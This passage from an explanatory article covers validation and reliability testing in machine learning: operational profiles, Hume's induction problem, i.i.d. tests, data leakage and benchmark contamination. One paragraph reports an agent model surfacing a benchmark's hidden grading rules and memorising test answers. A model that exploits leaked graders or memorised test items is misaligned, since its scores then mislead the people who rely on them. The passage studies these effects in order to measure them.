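Estimating the mix instead of declaring it would also be difficult, because the two kinds of substance are defined by the number of hazard statements, which is part of the answer the system is supposed to find. A usage log would show which substances people asked about, but nobody could sort them into the two kinds without looking up the answers. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest sorting by something visible in the input instead, such as the size of the molecule. The failure rates would then have to be measured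 again for the new kinds.

### Failure rates too low to test for

Some systems must fail so rarely that random testing cannot show they meet the requirement, even when the input distribution is known exactly. For civil aircraft, a common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement is not excessive.

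*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli) calculates how long a test would take. If the probability of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, the average time to a failure is ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Testers running 10,000 copies of the system at once would still wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

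Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result for a tester who has seen t₀ hours without a failure. If the tester started with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability of a further t hours without a failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of a million more is about 0.1%. The odds are even when t equals t₀, so a tester who wants even odds of a billion hours without a failure must already have seen a billion. The rule of three gives the same order of magnitude.

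Engineers have looked for ways around this. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program and found that reaching the target would mean removing 23 faults, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear. Another is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for every version.

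The limit is less severe for systems that rarely receive an input. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to expect a failure at the one-in-a-billion rate. If the system receives ten inputs a second, the testing would take more than a million years. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

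Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), noting that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. The main doubts had therefore shifted to questions such as whether testers could trust the test equipment and the program that judges the answers. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had only shown how much evidence a given claim needs, and left readers to judge whether they could gather it.

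A very low target failure rate also requires a very accurate profile. Suppose the profile omits some unusual kinds of input that make up one in a million inputs, and the program fails on 1% of those. They alone cause one failure per 100 million inputs, ten times a target of one per billion. Discovering these kinds would probably require a log of millions of inputs, and measuring the program's failure rate on them would take further tests.

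### The generator and future inputs

Suppose the multiplication model multiplies 100,000 random pairs of ten-digit numbers without a mistake. With 95% confidence, it fails on at most about 0.003% of such pairs. A finance department then uses it for budgets, which are full of round figures. Only one in 100,000 random ten-digit numbers ends in five zeros, so the test probably contained about two. If the model tends to miscount long runs of zeros, it could fail on the budgets every day, and the 0.003% bound would still be correct for random pairs.

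When the generator is known, a sample drawn from it is representative of it, but whether future inputs will follow the same distribution is a separate empirical question. Walkinshaw and colleagues write that the conclusions random testing supports about deployed software hold "assuming that the operational profile is accurate". Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, make a similar distinction for decisions about people. They use "external validity" to mean whether evidence extends to the people, circumstances and periods for which an institution will use a system, and hold that predictive accuracy cannot settle this.

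Running more random tests cannot show whether the test inputs resemble the ones users send, because every new test input comes from the same generator. That requires examining users' inputs or controlling how they are generated. The operator of an online card game can deal players' hands with the same shuffling program that dealt the test hands, and so has good reason to expect the two to match. The finance department does not draw its budget figures at random, so someone has to check whether they resemble the test inputs.

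## Whether the same-distribution assumption can be justified or tested

The finance department can compare the test inputs with its past budgets but not with next year's, which don't exist yet. It can only infer that next year's budgets will probably look like the old ones. In 1748 David Hume asked what justifies this kind of inference, and philosophers still disagree about the answer.

### Hume's problem and the sampling bound

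*Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) quotes a passage in which Hume separates the statement that the bread he ate in the past nourished him from the statement that similar bread will nourish him in future. Hume grants that people always infer the second from the first, but he asks anyone who thinks an argument connects them to produce it.

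*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) sets out Hume's argument that nobody can justify inferences from observed to unobserved cases. Logic alone can't justify them, because there is no contradiction in supposing that the next loaf of bread will be poisonous. Experience can't justify them either, because concluding that the future will resemble the past from the fact that it has done so until now is itself an inference of this kind.

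Hoeffding's inequality is a theorem, and neither part casts doubt on it. Hume's question arises when someone also assumes that April's mail will come from the same distribution as March's. This assumption is about the world, and neither the theorem nor the March emails entail it. Suppose one developer expects the spam filter to keep its 95% accuracy, and another expects it to fall to 70% on 1 April. Both expectations fit the March emails equally well, so labelling another million March emails would not help decide between them.

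Expressing the two expectations as probabilities doesn't help either. Call them h₁ and h₂, and let x be the March results. Since x is equally probable under both, Bayes's rule for updating probabilities gives

P(h₁ | x) / P(h₂ | x) = P(h₁) / P(h₂)

Someone who thought h₁ nine times as likely as h₂ before the test must still think so afterwards. The philosopher Karl Popper called this result "shattering". In an example that Martin and colleagues adapt from him, people look for swans only in Raleigh and see only white ones. They cannot tell whether all swans are white or all swans outside Raleigh are black. There may be good reasons to prefer h₁, such as the company having the same staff and customers in April, but the March score does not provide them.

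Computer scientists have mostly responded with guarantees that depend on stated assumptions. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, asks why seeing 500 black ravens should make anyone expect the next one to be black. He turns to PAC learning ("probably approximately correct"), a theory that Leslie Valiant began in 1984. Suppose a learner considers |H| possible rules, one of which is correct, and sees m examples drawn independently from one distribution. If

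m = (1/ε) · ln(|H|/δ)

then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all the examples has an error of at most ε on new draws from that distribution. With a million rules, 369 examples are enough for an error of at most 5% with 99% probability.

Aaronson thinks the theorem matters because it describes a substantial class of situations in which induction works, but he considers the same-distribution assumption its most serious drawback. The assumption fits a student who prepares for an exam by solving last year's problems, but not a scientist like Einstein who predicts phenomena unlike any observed before.

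A conditional guarantee is still useful because people can discuss whether April's mail should be like March's, using facts about the staff, the customers and the season, instead of asking in general why anyone should trust the filter. It also helps when a prediction fails. Suppose the filter gets 5% of 1,000 random March emails wrong and 15% of 1,000 random April emails. If both samples came from one distribution, the chance of so large a gap would be less than one in 10,000. The developers can therefore rule out chance as the likely explanation and look for what changed.

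### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the "no-free-lunch" theorems, which seem to make Hume's problem worse for machine learning. People often take them to mean that no learning method is better than any other.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the no-free-lunch theorems with someone who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible sequences of tasty and not tasty. Any prediction rule makes no mistakes on one sequence, one mistake on three sequences, two mistakes on another three, and three mistakes on the last. If all eight sequences are equally likely, every rule is wrong half the time on average.

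The same happens with classification. If bowls differ only in whether they are hot, bright and smelly, there are eight kinds. Someone who has tasted six kinds can still label the other two in four ways, and every guess does equally well when averaged over those four. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On this view, cross-validation, which picks the model that does best on held-back data, is no better justified than "anti-cross-validation", which picks the worst.

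Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the conclusion depends on treating all possibilities as equally likely. Under that assumption, earlier breakfasts carry no information about the next one, so Wolpert has assumed that learning is impossible. They argue that he needs to justify this assumption and has not done so. A weaker result still holds: any method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method would do well. Every such method therefore works only where certain assumptions hold.

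If the data are i.i.d., ordinary validation is provably better than anti-cross-validation, which picks the candidate with the most validation mistakes. Suppose developers train m candidate filters on half of n emails and keep the one with the fewest mistakes on the other half. On average, its error exceeds the best candidate's by at most √(ln m / n), which is 4.3 percentage points for 40 filters and 2,000 emails. By the same reasoning, anti-cross-validation picks a filter whose error is, on average, close to the worst candidate's.

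The theorems also concern learning a rule, which is different from measuring a rule's accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible way of labelling the emails, including a random one. If coin flips decided which emails counted as spam, any filter would be wrong about half the time, and 1,000 random test emails would almost certainly reveal this. Only someone certain in advance that the labels were random could attribute 950 correct answers to luck. The theorems are more troubling for April's mail, which the test could not sample, because for every way that mail might suit the filter, there is another way it might not.

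The developers have to defend the assumption that April's mail will resemble March's in the respects that affect the filter. They don't have to defend the broader principle that nature is uniform, which Hume thought all inductive inference relies on. The philosopher Elliott Sober saw a fallacy in Hume's view, because the fact that every inference needs some assumption doesn't imply that they all need the same one.

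That claim needs support too. The developers might say that the mail changed little from month to month last year, but this helps only if this year is like last year, which again needs support, so Hume's circle has become a regress. The philosopher Samir Okasha finds the regress less troubling than a single enormous assumption about the world, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not think this settles the matter. They note that the regress soon leads to assumptions that nobody reached by machine learning, and conclude that this leaves the original problem of induction. Companies install spam filters without solving that problem. They stop at an assumption that nobody involved has a specific reason to doubt, which is reasonable as long as someone has looked for such reasons.

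### The charge of circularity

Kim and Kang (2026) go further in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, arguing that in some cases a learning guarantee based on the i.i.d. assumption presupposes its own conclusion. They define learning so that a machine has learned a statement only if it can derive that statement from axioms, definitions and a record of its observations. No finite record entails that the data are i.i.d., so a derivation that uses this assumption must add it as an axiom.

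They apply this to a machine meant to learn true probabilities, such as the chance of rain each day. The machine makes an error, in their sense, when its forecast differs from the true chance. But rain on Tuesday doesn't show whether the chance that day was 30%, 50% or 90%. Counting the machine's errors would require knowing the true chance for each day, which is what the machine is meant to learn. Assuming that the days are identically distributed fills this gap by assuming that the chance was the same every day, which is itself a claim about what is to be learned.

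A validation score avoids this difficulty because developers can see both the filter's output and the label a person gave the email, and they count a mistake when the two differ. Kim and Kang prove circularity only for the case where the target is the true probability itself.

The argument does not extend to the filter's expected error, although that is also a probability. Assuming that this probability is the same for every draw leaves its value open, and the data then narrow it down. By Hoeffding's inequality, 50 mistakes in 1,000 emails put it between 0.7% and 9.3%, while 400 mistakes put it between 35.7% and 44.3%. Similarly, assuming that a coin has the same chance of heads on every flip does not specify that chance.

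Kim and Kang are right that no finite record entails the i.i.d. assumption, which is a formal version of Hume's point. They require a learning machine to prove with certainty that its estimates will converge on the truth, a much higher standard than a validation score is meant to meet. They grant that PAC learning is very useful for working out how many examples a task requires.

In another case that meets their standard, the task is to find what share a particular sentence makes up of all the sentences people have used up to a certain date. A machine with the complete collection can count, so it doesn't need the i.i.d. assumption, but this works only because nothing is missing. A sentence nobody has yet used would get a probability of zero, and Kim and Kang leave how to define its true probability as an open problem.

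### Lists instead of distributions

If a complete record removes the need for the i.i.d. assumption, perhaps developers should talk about records instead of distributions. In *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, Höltgen and Williamson (2024) recommend this wherever the data describe people. They accept that a distribution can be a useful idealisation for a roulette wheel, whose behaviour is very stable, but deny that any distribution generates loan applicants.

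Suppose three people among millions of loan records share a combination of high income and other favourable attributes, and two of them defaulted. It would be odd to say that the true probability of default for such people is two thirds, since one more person would change it to a half or three quarters. The figure also depends on whether the records cover ten years or twenty, and on which attributes someone chose to record. Höltgen and Williamson conclude that people construct such probabilities rather than discover them.

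They illustrate this with models that predict income from US census data. For each of the four largest states, they trained some models on data from 2017 and others on data from 2014 to 2017, then compared the predictions for 2018. With their tuned models, the choice of training period changed about 10% of the predictions by at least 10% but hardly changed accuracy. An average score can therefore be fairly stable even when a particular person's predicted probability depends on an arbitrary choice.

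In place of a distribution, Höltgen and Williamson use an urn, which works like a finite list. Suppose a list has ten emails and the filter gets two of them wrong. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten:

| Mistakes among the five chosen emails | Error rate in the sample | Number of choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 56 |
| 1 | 20%, the same as on the whole list | 140 |
| 2 | 40% | 56 |

As the sample size grows, the share of possible samples that are misleading shrinks. The margin of error for a random audit of April's mail is based on this kind of counting, which is valid wherever the emails came from. Höltgen and Williamson prove a similar result for training. If the training set is large enough, then for most ways of drawing it from the urn, every model in a suitably limited class has a similar error rate on the training set and on the rest of the urn.

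Probability enters only when someone picks a sample. If a random number generator makes all 252 choices equally likely, the chance of a misleading sample equals the share of samples that are misleading. Höltgen and Williamson point out that giving every draw the same probability is an additional assumption. Testers who draw the sample themselves have good grounds for it because they control the generator, and they don't need to assume anything about how people write emails. Höltgen and Williamson accept talk of distributions for stable devices such as these generators.

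Future emails are not on the list. Suppose the first five emails arrived in March and the other five in April, and the testers label the five they have at the end of March. This is one of the 252 possible choices, but it was determined by the dates of the emails, not drawn at random. If both mistakes are among the April emails, the filter has an error rate of 0% in the test and 40% afterwards. The April emails had no chance of being chosen, so it doesn't help that most of the other choices would have been less misleading. Treating the March emails as a random choice from both months assumes the connection between past and future that Hume asked about.

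Höltgen and Williamson don't claim to have removed this problem. They write that without assumptions about the future, nobody can say in absolute terms how good predictions will be. They don't reject validation, but they want developers to say how the training, validation and deployment populations are related instead of assuming that all three come from one distribution.

This is good advice even for someone who has no objection to distributions. A developer can write P without deciding whether it covers other companies or next year's mail, but a list of emails has definite start and end dates. When a process is stable, a distribution is still a convenient way to describe it. Höltgen and Williamson acknowledge that many languages may be stable enough for this.

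### Non-ergodic environments

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, claim that no such stability exists where human intelligence is involved. In arguing that artificial general intelligence is impossible, they claim that nobody can adequately sample the behaviour of people and their environments, because it is non-ergodic. A process is ergodic with respect to some quantity if the average over one long run equals the average over many parallel runs.

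In an example from Ole Peters, a gambler's wealth is multiplied each round by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many gamblers, wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But over a long run almost every gambler loses about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. The average across gamblers is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to any one of them.

Non-ergodicity doesn't imply that a distribution changes, so it doesn't support Landgrebe and Smith's inference that the deployment distribution in human settings will always differ from the training distribution. In the gamble, wealth is non-ergodic, but the multipliers are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Anyone who watches 1,000 rounds can estimate, to within 4.3 percentage points, how often wealth will be multiplied by 1.5 in later rounds.

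Another example is a bag in which half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%. Someone draws one coin and flips it forever. The process is non-ergodic because the long-run share of heads is either 90% or 10%, while the average over many people who each draw a coin is 50%. Even so, the first 1,000 flips are an excellent guide to that coin's later flips.

A validation score can also mislead when the process is ergodic. Suppose a company's mail switches at random between two patterns, on average once every ten years. The averages settle down over centuries, as ergodicity requires, but a test in the month before a switch is a poor guide to the month after it. The score's reliability depends on how much the mail changes between the test and the period of use, which can't be determined just by knowing whether the process is ergodic.

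Landgrebe and Smith are right that a low error on one distribution guarantees nothing about another. But that is no reason to expect the filter to fail, since many differences between March's mail and April's don't affect its error rate. Random audits of live emails also work whether or not the process that produced the emails was ergodic.

### Tests of i.i.d. data

Developers can check part of the assumption against data they already have. Li, Mueller and Yao (2025), in *A General Test for Independent and Identically Distributed Hypothesis*, take "the data are i.i.d." as the null hypothesis, meaning the claim that a test tries to reject. Most earlier tests look for a particular violation, such as a sudden change in the average or a correlation between neighbouring values. The few general ones handle only single numbers. This test also works for images and networks, because it requires only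 a function that compares two items, for example by how similar they are. It proceeds as follows:

1. Compare every pair of items in the sequence.
2. Add up the results for pairs that are close together in the sequence, then widen the window in steps until it includes every pair.
3. For each window, subtract the total that one would expect from the average over all pairs. If the data are i.i.d., being close together makes no difference to how similar two items are, so the remainder should be small.
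4. Take the largest remainder, and use random simulation to estimate how large it would get by chance if the data were i.i.d. Reject the hypothesis if the actual value is larger than, say, 95% of the simulated ones.

A related property is exchangeability, which means that every order of the same items is equally probable. All i.i.d. data are exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be independent. The flips of the coin from the bag are exchangeable, but they aren't independent for someone who doesn't know which kind of coin it is, because each flip gives information about the next. Exchangeability across the two months would be enough to justify using the March score as an estimate for April, because the March emails would then be equivalent to a random sample from both months together.

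Developers can test whether the filter's mistakes are exchangeable within March by looking at when they occurred. Suppose that of the 50 mistakes in 1,000 test emails, 15 fall among the first 500 to arrive and 35 among the last 500. Randomly shuffling the emails would produce a split this uneven less than once in 100 times, so the developers can reject exchangeability and conclude that something changed during the month.

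Testing the same-distribution assumption requires the emails' arrival dates. Shuffling makes any set of emails exchangeable, so a test on the shuffled file would be very unlikely to detect even a complete change in the mail on 15 March.

Failing to reject the hypothesis is weak evidence that it is true. If the filter's error rate rose from 5% to 6% halfway through the month, a standard comparison of the two halves would detect the change only about one time in ten. More March emails would make the test more sensitive to changes within March.

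A test that uses only the March emails cannot detect a change on 1 April. Those emails have the same probabilities whether or not the mail is going to change, so the test will reject the hypothesis equally often in both cases. Li and colleagues also mention tests that check exchangeability as data arrive and raise an alarm soon after it fails. Such a test could detect the change in April, but only after the filter had sorted some of the changed mail.

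## When the validation set is not independent of the model

A validation score can mislead even if the mail never changes, because shuffling the data before the split does not make the validation examples independent of each other or of the model. The data may contain many records of one person, the validation answers may be in the training data, or the developers may have checked the filter against the same validation set so often that they have fitted it to that set.

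### One hundred volunteers, 100,000 emails

In an example from MIT's *Lecture Notes 7* (2024), researchers want to predict people's salaries from their emails. They have only 100 volunteers, so they take 1,000 emails from each and split the resulting 100,000 rows at random into a training set and a validation set.

If the researchers hold back a fifth of the rows, each volunteer has about 800 emails in the training set and 200 in the validation set, all labelled with that volunteer's salary. A model can do very well by recognising the writer from a signature or a favourite greeting and repeating the salary from the training data. As with the photographs of drivers, the score holds only for people in the data, whose salaries the researchers already know.

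The remedy is again to split by person (a grouped split), for example by holding back every email from 20 volunteers and training on emails from the other 80. The score is then much less certain than it would be if the 20,000 held-back emails were independent. Suppose a prediction counts as wrong if it misses the salary by more than 10%. By Hoeffding's inequality, 20,000 independent emails would give a margin of about ±1 percentage point on the error rate at 95% confidence. But the researchers have drawn only 20 people, so the margin is about ±30 points.

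The ±30 points allow for the worst case, in which the model gets either all of a person's emails right or all of them wrong. Usually the emails carry somewhat more information than that. If ρ is the correlation between the model's errors on two emails from the same person, then n emails, with m from each person, are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, the 20,000 emails are worth 198. Collecting ten times as many emails from the same 20 people would raise that to 200, whereas doubling the number of people would double it.

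The researchers can use their volunteers more efficiently by dividing them into five groups of 20 and holding back each group in turn, so that each volunteer is tested once as a new person. The evidence then comes from 100 people, and collecting more email from them would not increase that number.

### Splits by place and date

Records can also be related because they are close in space or time. Suppose ecologists train a model to recognise forest types in satellite images, using plots they have surveyed on the ground. Neighbouring plots share soil, weather and logging history. After a random split, almost every validation plot has a training plot nearby, so a model can score well by giving each plot its neighbour's label. A split by place prevents this by holding back whole districts, often with an empty strip around them so that no training plot is just across the border.

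A split by date does the same for time. Thomas, for example, advises validating grocery forecasts on the last two weeks of the data. If each record includes the previous month's sales, the developers should also leave a one-month gap between the training and validation periods. Otherwise, the first validation records would contain sales the model has already trained on.

Splits by district or date can be too pessimistic. Suppose the forest model gets 10% of plots wrong within a kilometre of a training plot and 40% wrong farther away. A random split would give an error of about 10%, and a split by district about 40%. If 70% of the map lies within a kilometre of a training plot, the error over the whole map is 19%, which neither split gives. Holding back whole districts tests whether the model works in unvisited forests, which is harder than filling the gaps between visited plots. Splits by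 date have a milder version of this problem, because the developers will probably retrain the model on all the data, including the latest weeks, before release. The released model may therefore do better than the one they tested.

The split should therefore imitate the intended use. A random split of the salary data would be fair for a model that will be used only on new emails from the same 100 people. For the forest map, the ecologists could avoid having to choose a split by visiting a random sample of places across the whole map after training the model. The margin of error of this random audit would not depend on how the training plots were clustered.

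### Leakage from data preparation

Machine-learning researchers call it "leakage" when information about validation examples reaches the model through training or data preparation. This can happen when the same example appears in both the training and validation sets, or when an input records the answer after the fact. In a spam filter, for example, the input might include a note that a user later moved the email to the spam folder.

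Leakage is harder to notice when it happens before the split. Suppose a medical study records 10,000 genetic markers, each present or absent, for 100 patients, and coin flips decide both the markers and the diagnoses. No marker can predict the diagnosis, but the best of the 10,000 will match it in about 69 patients by luck. If the researchers pick this marker first and then split the patients at random, it will also be right for about 69% of the held-back patients, because their data was used to select it. For new patients it will be right half the time. To avoid this, the researchers have to split first and choose the marker using only the training patients.

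*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) mentions David Freedman's well-known simulation of this mistake. Freedman generated variables with no relation to the outcome, kept the ones that looked significant, and fitted a regression to them on the same data. The regression showed significant relationships where none existed.

The mistake is common in published science. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collects reviews from many fields in which researchers reread papers that used machine learning and found leakage, sometimes along with other faults. They found problems in all 62 papers in a radiology review, 48 of 71 in clinical epidemiology, 53 of 100 in neuropsychiatry and 11 of 58 in software engineering. Each team chose its own papers and looked for its own list of faults, so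 these shares are not error rates for whole fields. But they are high enough that a reader should ask how researchers split their data before trusting the resulting score.

### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on text from much of the web, and the web contains benchmarks, the published sets of test questions used to compare models. A benchmark's questions can therefore end up in the training data by accident, which researchers call contamination.

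*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tests for contamination in four public base models (language models not yet trained to follow instructions). The test gives a model a few solved examples and a question from a benchmark, then lets it keep writing after it has answered. Some of the models wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, in their original order and with the official answers. One output reproduced a typing error, "examble", from the original. A question counts as leaked only if the complete question, any answer options and the official answer all match, apart from capitals and spacing.

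The test covers 20 benchmarks, including HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The last column below gives each model's average score if every leaked question counts as wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
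| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash drops from first place to last, but the adjusted scores are best read as lower limits. Its HumanEval score falls from 100% to 3.7%, although it could presumably have solved many of those problems without having seen them. The count of leaked questions can also be too low, because a model may have trained on a question without repeating it word for word. For example, all four models had a count of zero on a set of 500 mathematics problems, which doesn't prove they had never seen the problems.

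To measure how contamination affects a score, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models on web text to which they had added between zero and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 competition problems in the MATH benchmark's test set. Models trained with ten copies or fewer solved hardly more problems than those trained with none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. The scores fell back to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, so the models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics they could use elsewhere.

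The largest of these models had 344 million parameters, far fewer than leading models have, so the figure of 100 copies may not apply to leading models. In the experiment, larger models gained more from the same number of copies, which suggests that a leading model might need fewer. But training for longer on fresh text reduced the effect, and developers train leading models on a great deal of text.

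For agents, which carry out whole tasks on a computer, hidden grading rules can leak as well as questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a task that asks for a four-part harmonisation in the style of Bach but does not specify vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, the model Kimi-K3.1-Pro gave the four ranges that the hidden tests check. This case alone is weak evidence, because a musician could guess ordinary vocal ranges. A comparison on 63 tasks from the same benchmark is stronger evidence. While solving them, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's output included apparent hidden rules on nine tasks, compared with one for its predecessor. An automatic judge counted these cases, so some of the nine may be false alarms.

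Another way to look for contamination is to change the tasks slightly. Small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks lowered Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. This suggests that the original scores were partly specific to the original tasks, although the changed tasks may also be somewhat harder.

### Many models and one validation set

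The validation set influences the filter whenever developers use it to decide which version to keep, even if no validation email enters the training data. How much this matters depends on whether they decided what to try before they saw any scores.

Suppose they list k filters in advance. Each has its own small chance of an unlucky validation sample, and adding up these chances gives a margin that holds for all k filters at once:

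ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

Here δ is the accepted risk of being wrong, 0.05 for 95% confidence. With 10,000 validation emails, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one filter, 2.3 for 1,000 filters and 3.0 for a million. Trying many filters therefore widens the margin surprisingly little, and the margin still covers whichever filter turns out to be best. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) states the bound in a more general form.

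Validation scores overstate accuracy much more if the developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next. Imagine 1,000 filters that label every email by a coin flip. On the 10,000 validation emails, they all score close to 50%, typically about 0.4 percentage points above or below. The developers then build one more filter, which takes a majority vote of the 1,000 after reversing the votes of those that scored below 50%. Each filter's votes, after any reversal, are right on slightly more than half of these particular emails. The majority vote therefore gets about 60% of the validation emails right, but on new emails it is still right only half the time.

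The 2.3-point margin covers the original 1,000 filters but not the combined one, which was not on the list and which nobody could have built without the scores. The combined filter depends on which of the 1,000 scored above 50%, so a list drawn up in advance would have to include all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible results. For a list of that length, the formula gives a margin of about 19 points.

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, give the general rates. For k models fixed in advance and scored on n examples, the error of the scores grows in proportion to √(ln k / n). For models chosen using earlier scores, it can grow in proportion to √(k/n) in the worst case. Both rates omit constant factors. Going from 1,000 models to a million multiplies the first by about 1.4 and the second by about 32.

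### The reusable holdout

Developers could avoid this error by collecting a new validation set for every decision, but that is expensive. Dwork and colleagues found a way to use one set many times. In their procedure, called Thresholdout, the developers can do anything they like with the training data, but they can consult the validation set (the "holdout") only through a program:

1. The developers submit a filter.
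2. The program compares the filter's average score on the training set with its average on the validation set.
3. If the two are close, the program reports only that they are close.
4. If they are far apart, the program reports this and returns an average to which it has added random noise.

The coin-flip filters show why this helps. Each scores about 50% on both sets, so the program answers "close" 1,000 times. The developers can't build the combined filter because they never learn which filters were slightly lucky on the validation emails.

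The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group while revealing little about any one member. With this noise, swapping any single validation email for another would leave the probabilities of the program's answers almost unchanged. Developers who see only these answers can't fit a filter closely to particular emails. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the validation set, as long as the developers don't submit too many filters that overfit the training data. According to Feldman and colleagues, adding noise reduces the worst-case error from about √(k/n) to about k^(1/4)/√n. For 1,000 scores on 10,000 emails, this is a reduction from 0.32 to 0.06, again ignoring constant factors.

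Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt's Ladder, a simpler scheme from the same year, publishes a new score only when a submission clearly beats the best one so far. Neither scheme protects against related records, because both guarantees assume that the validation examples are i.i.d. Most developers have continued to look at the exact score as often as they like, and this has done much less damage than the theory allows.

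### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers for almost ten years on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories). If this repeated use had made the reported accuracies too high, the classifiers would score lower on fresh images.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They took pictures from the same sources, used the original labelling instructions and, for ImageNet, accepted only photographs uploaded at around the same time as the originals. They then tested a wide range of published models on 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to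 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model went from 83% to 72%. With test sets of this size, chance accounts for only about one point of the drop.

The remaining explanations were that the models had adapted to the old test images or that the new images were different. Recht and colleagues reasoned that if reusing the test images had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because researchers had developed them after many more rounds of tuning. But the best CIFAR-10 model lost 2.9 points, while a method from before the deep learning era lost 12.5. The models' ranking hardly changed on either dataset.

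They suspected that the new images were slightly harder, and sketched a simple model of how this could produce the pattern. Each classifier has a skill s, each image has a difficulty, and the classifier's accuracy depends on s minus the average difficulty μ through the bell curve's cumulative distribution Φ. In the simplest version,

accuracy = Φ(s − μ)

The formula closely matches their CIFAR-10 results. If μ rises just enough to take the old method from 85.6% to 73.1%, the formula predicts that the best model will fall from 98.4% to 95.5%, which is the accuracy they measured. For the other five CIFAR-10 models in their summary, its predictions are correct to within about half a point. A single increase in difficulty therefore explains why weaker models lost more, and there is no sign that reuse further reduced the newest models' accuracy.

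Recht and colleagues also had direct evidence from ImageNet that difficulty matters. In the labelling procedure, several people see each image, and the share who select it as an example of its category is recorded. When Recht and colleagues chose new images whose shares matched those in the original dataset, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the old images. When they chose only the images that people selected most often, it was 2.1 points higher than on the old images. All the new images came from the same pool and had correct labels, yet the choice among them changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

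If reusing a validation set inflated every model's score by about the same amount, the order of the models would not change, so an unchanged order does not rule out this inflation.

### The reply about noisy matching

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a reason why the new ImageNet images were harder even though Recht and colleagues had matched them to the old ones. The paper illustrates this with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads all ten times. These have the same record as the coins that always land heads, but on the next ten flips they will land heads only about half the time.

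Recht and colleagues had used about ten people's answers to estimate how often people select each image. Their pool of candidate photographs contained many more doubtful images than ImageNet, whose creators had already filtered theirs. A candidate that seven out of ten people selected was therefore more likely than an ImageNet photograph with the same count to be a poor image whose count was high by chance. Engstrom and colleagues showed each image in both sets to 40 new people. These people selected the old images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%, whereas people in the original measurements had selected the new ones slightly more often.

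After correcting for this, they estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point average drop on ImageNet remained unexplained. This confirms the suspicion that harder images caused most of the drop. It also weakens part of the case against reuse as a cause. Recht and colleagues had found that each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet images came with 1.1 points on the new ones, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. After the correction, the ratio was 1.01 ± 0.09, which still shows no sign of overfitting, but newer models' gains are no longer clearly larger on the new images. The remaining 3.6 points could come from other small differences between the images or from reuse, and Engstrom and colleagues could not separate the two.

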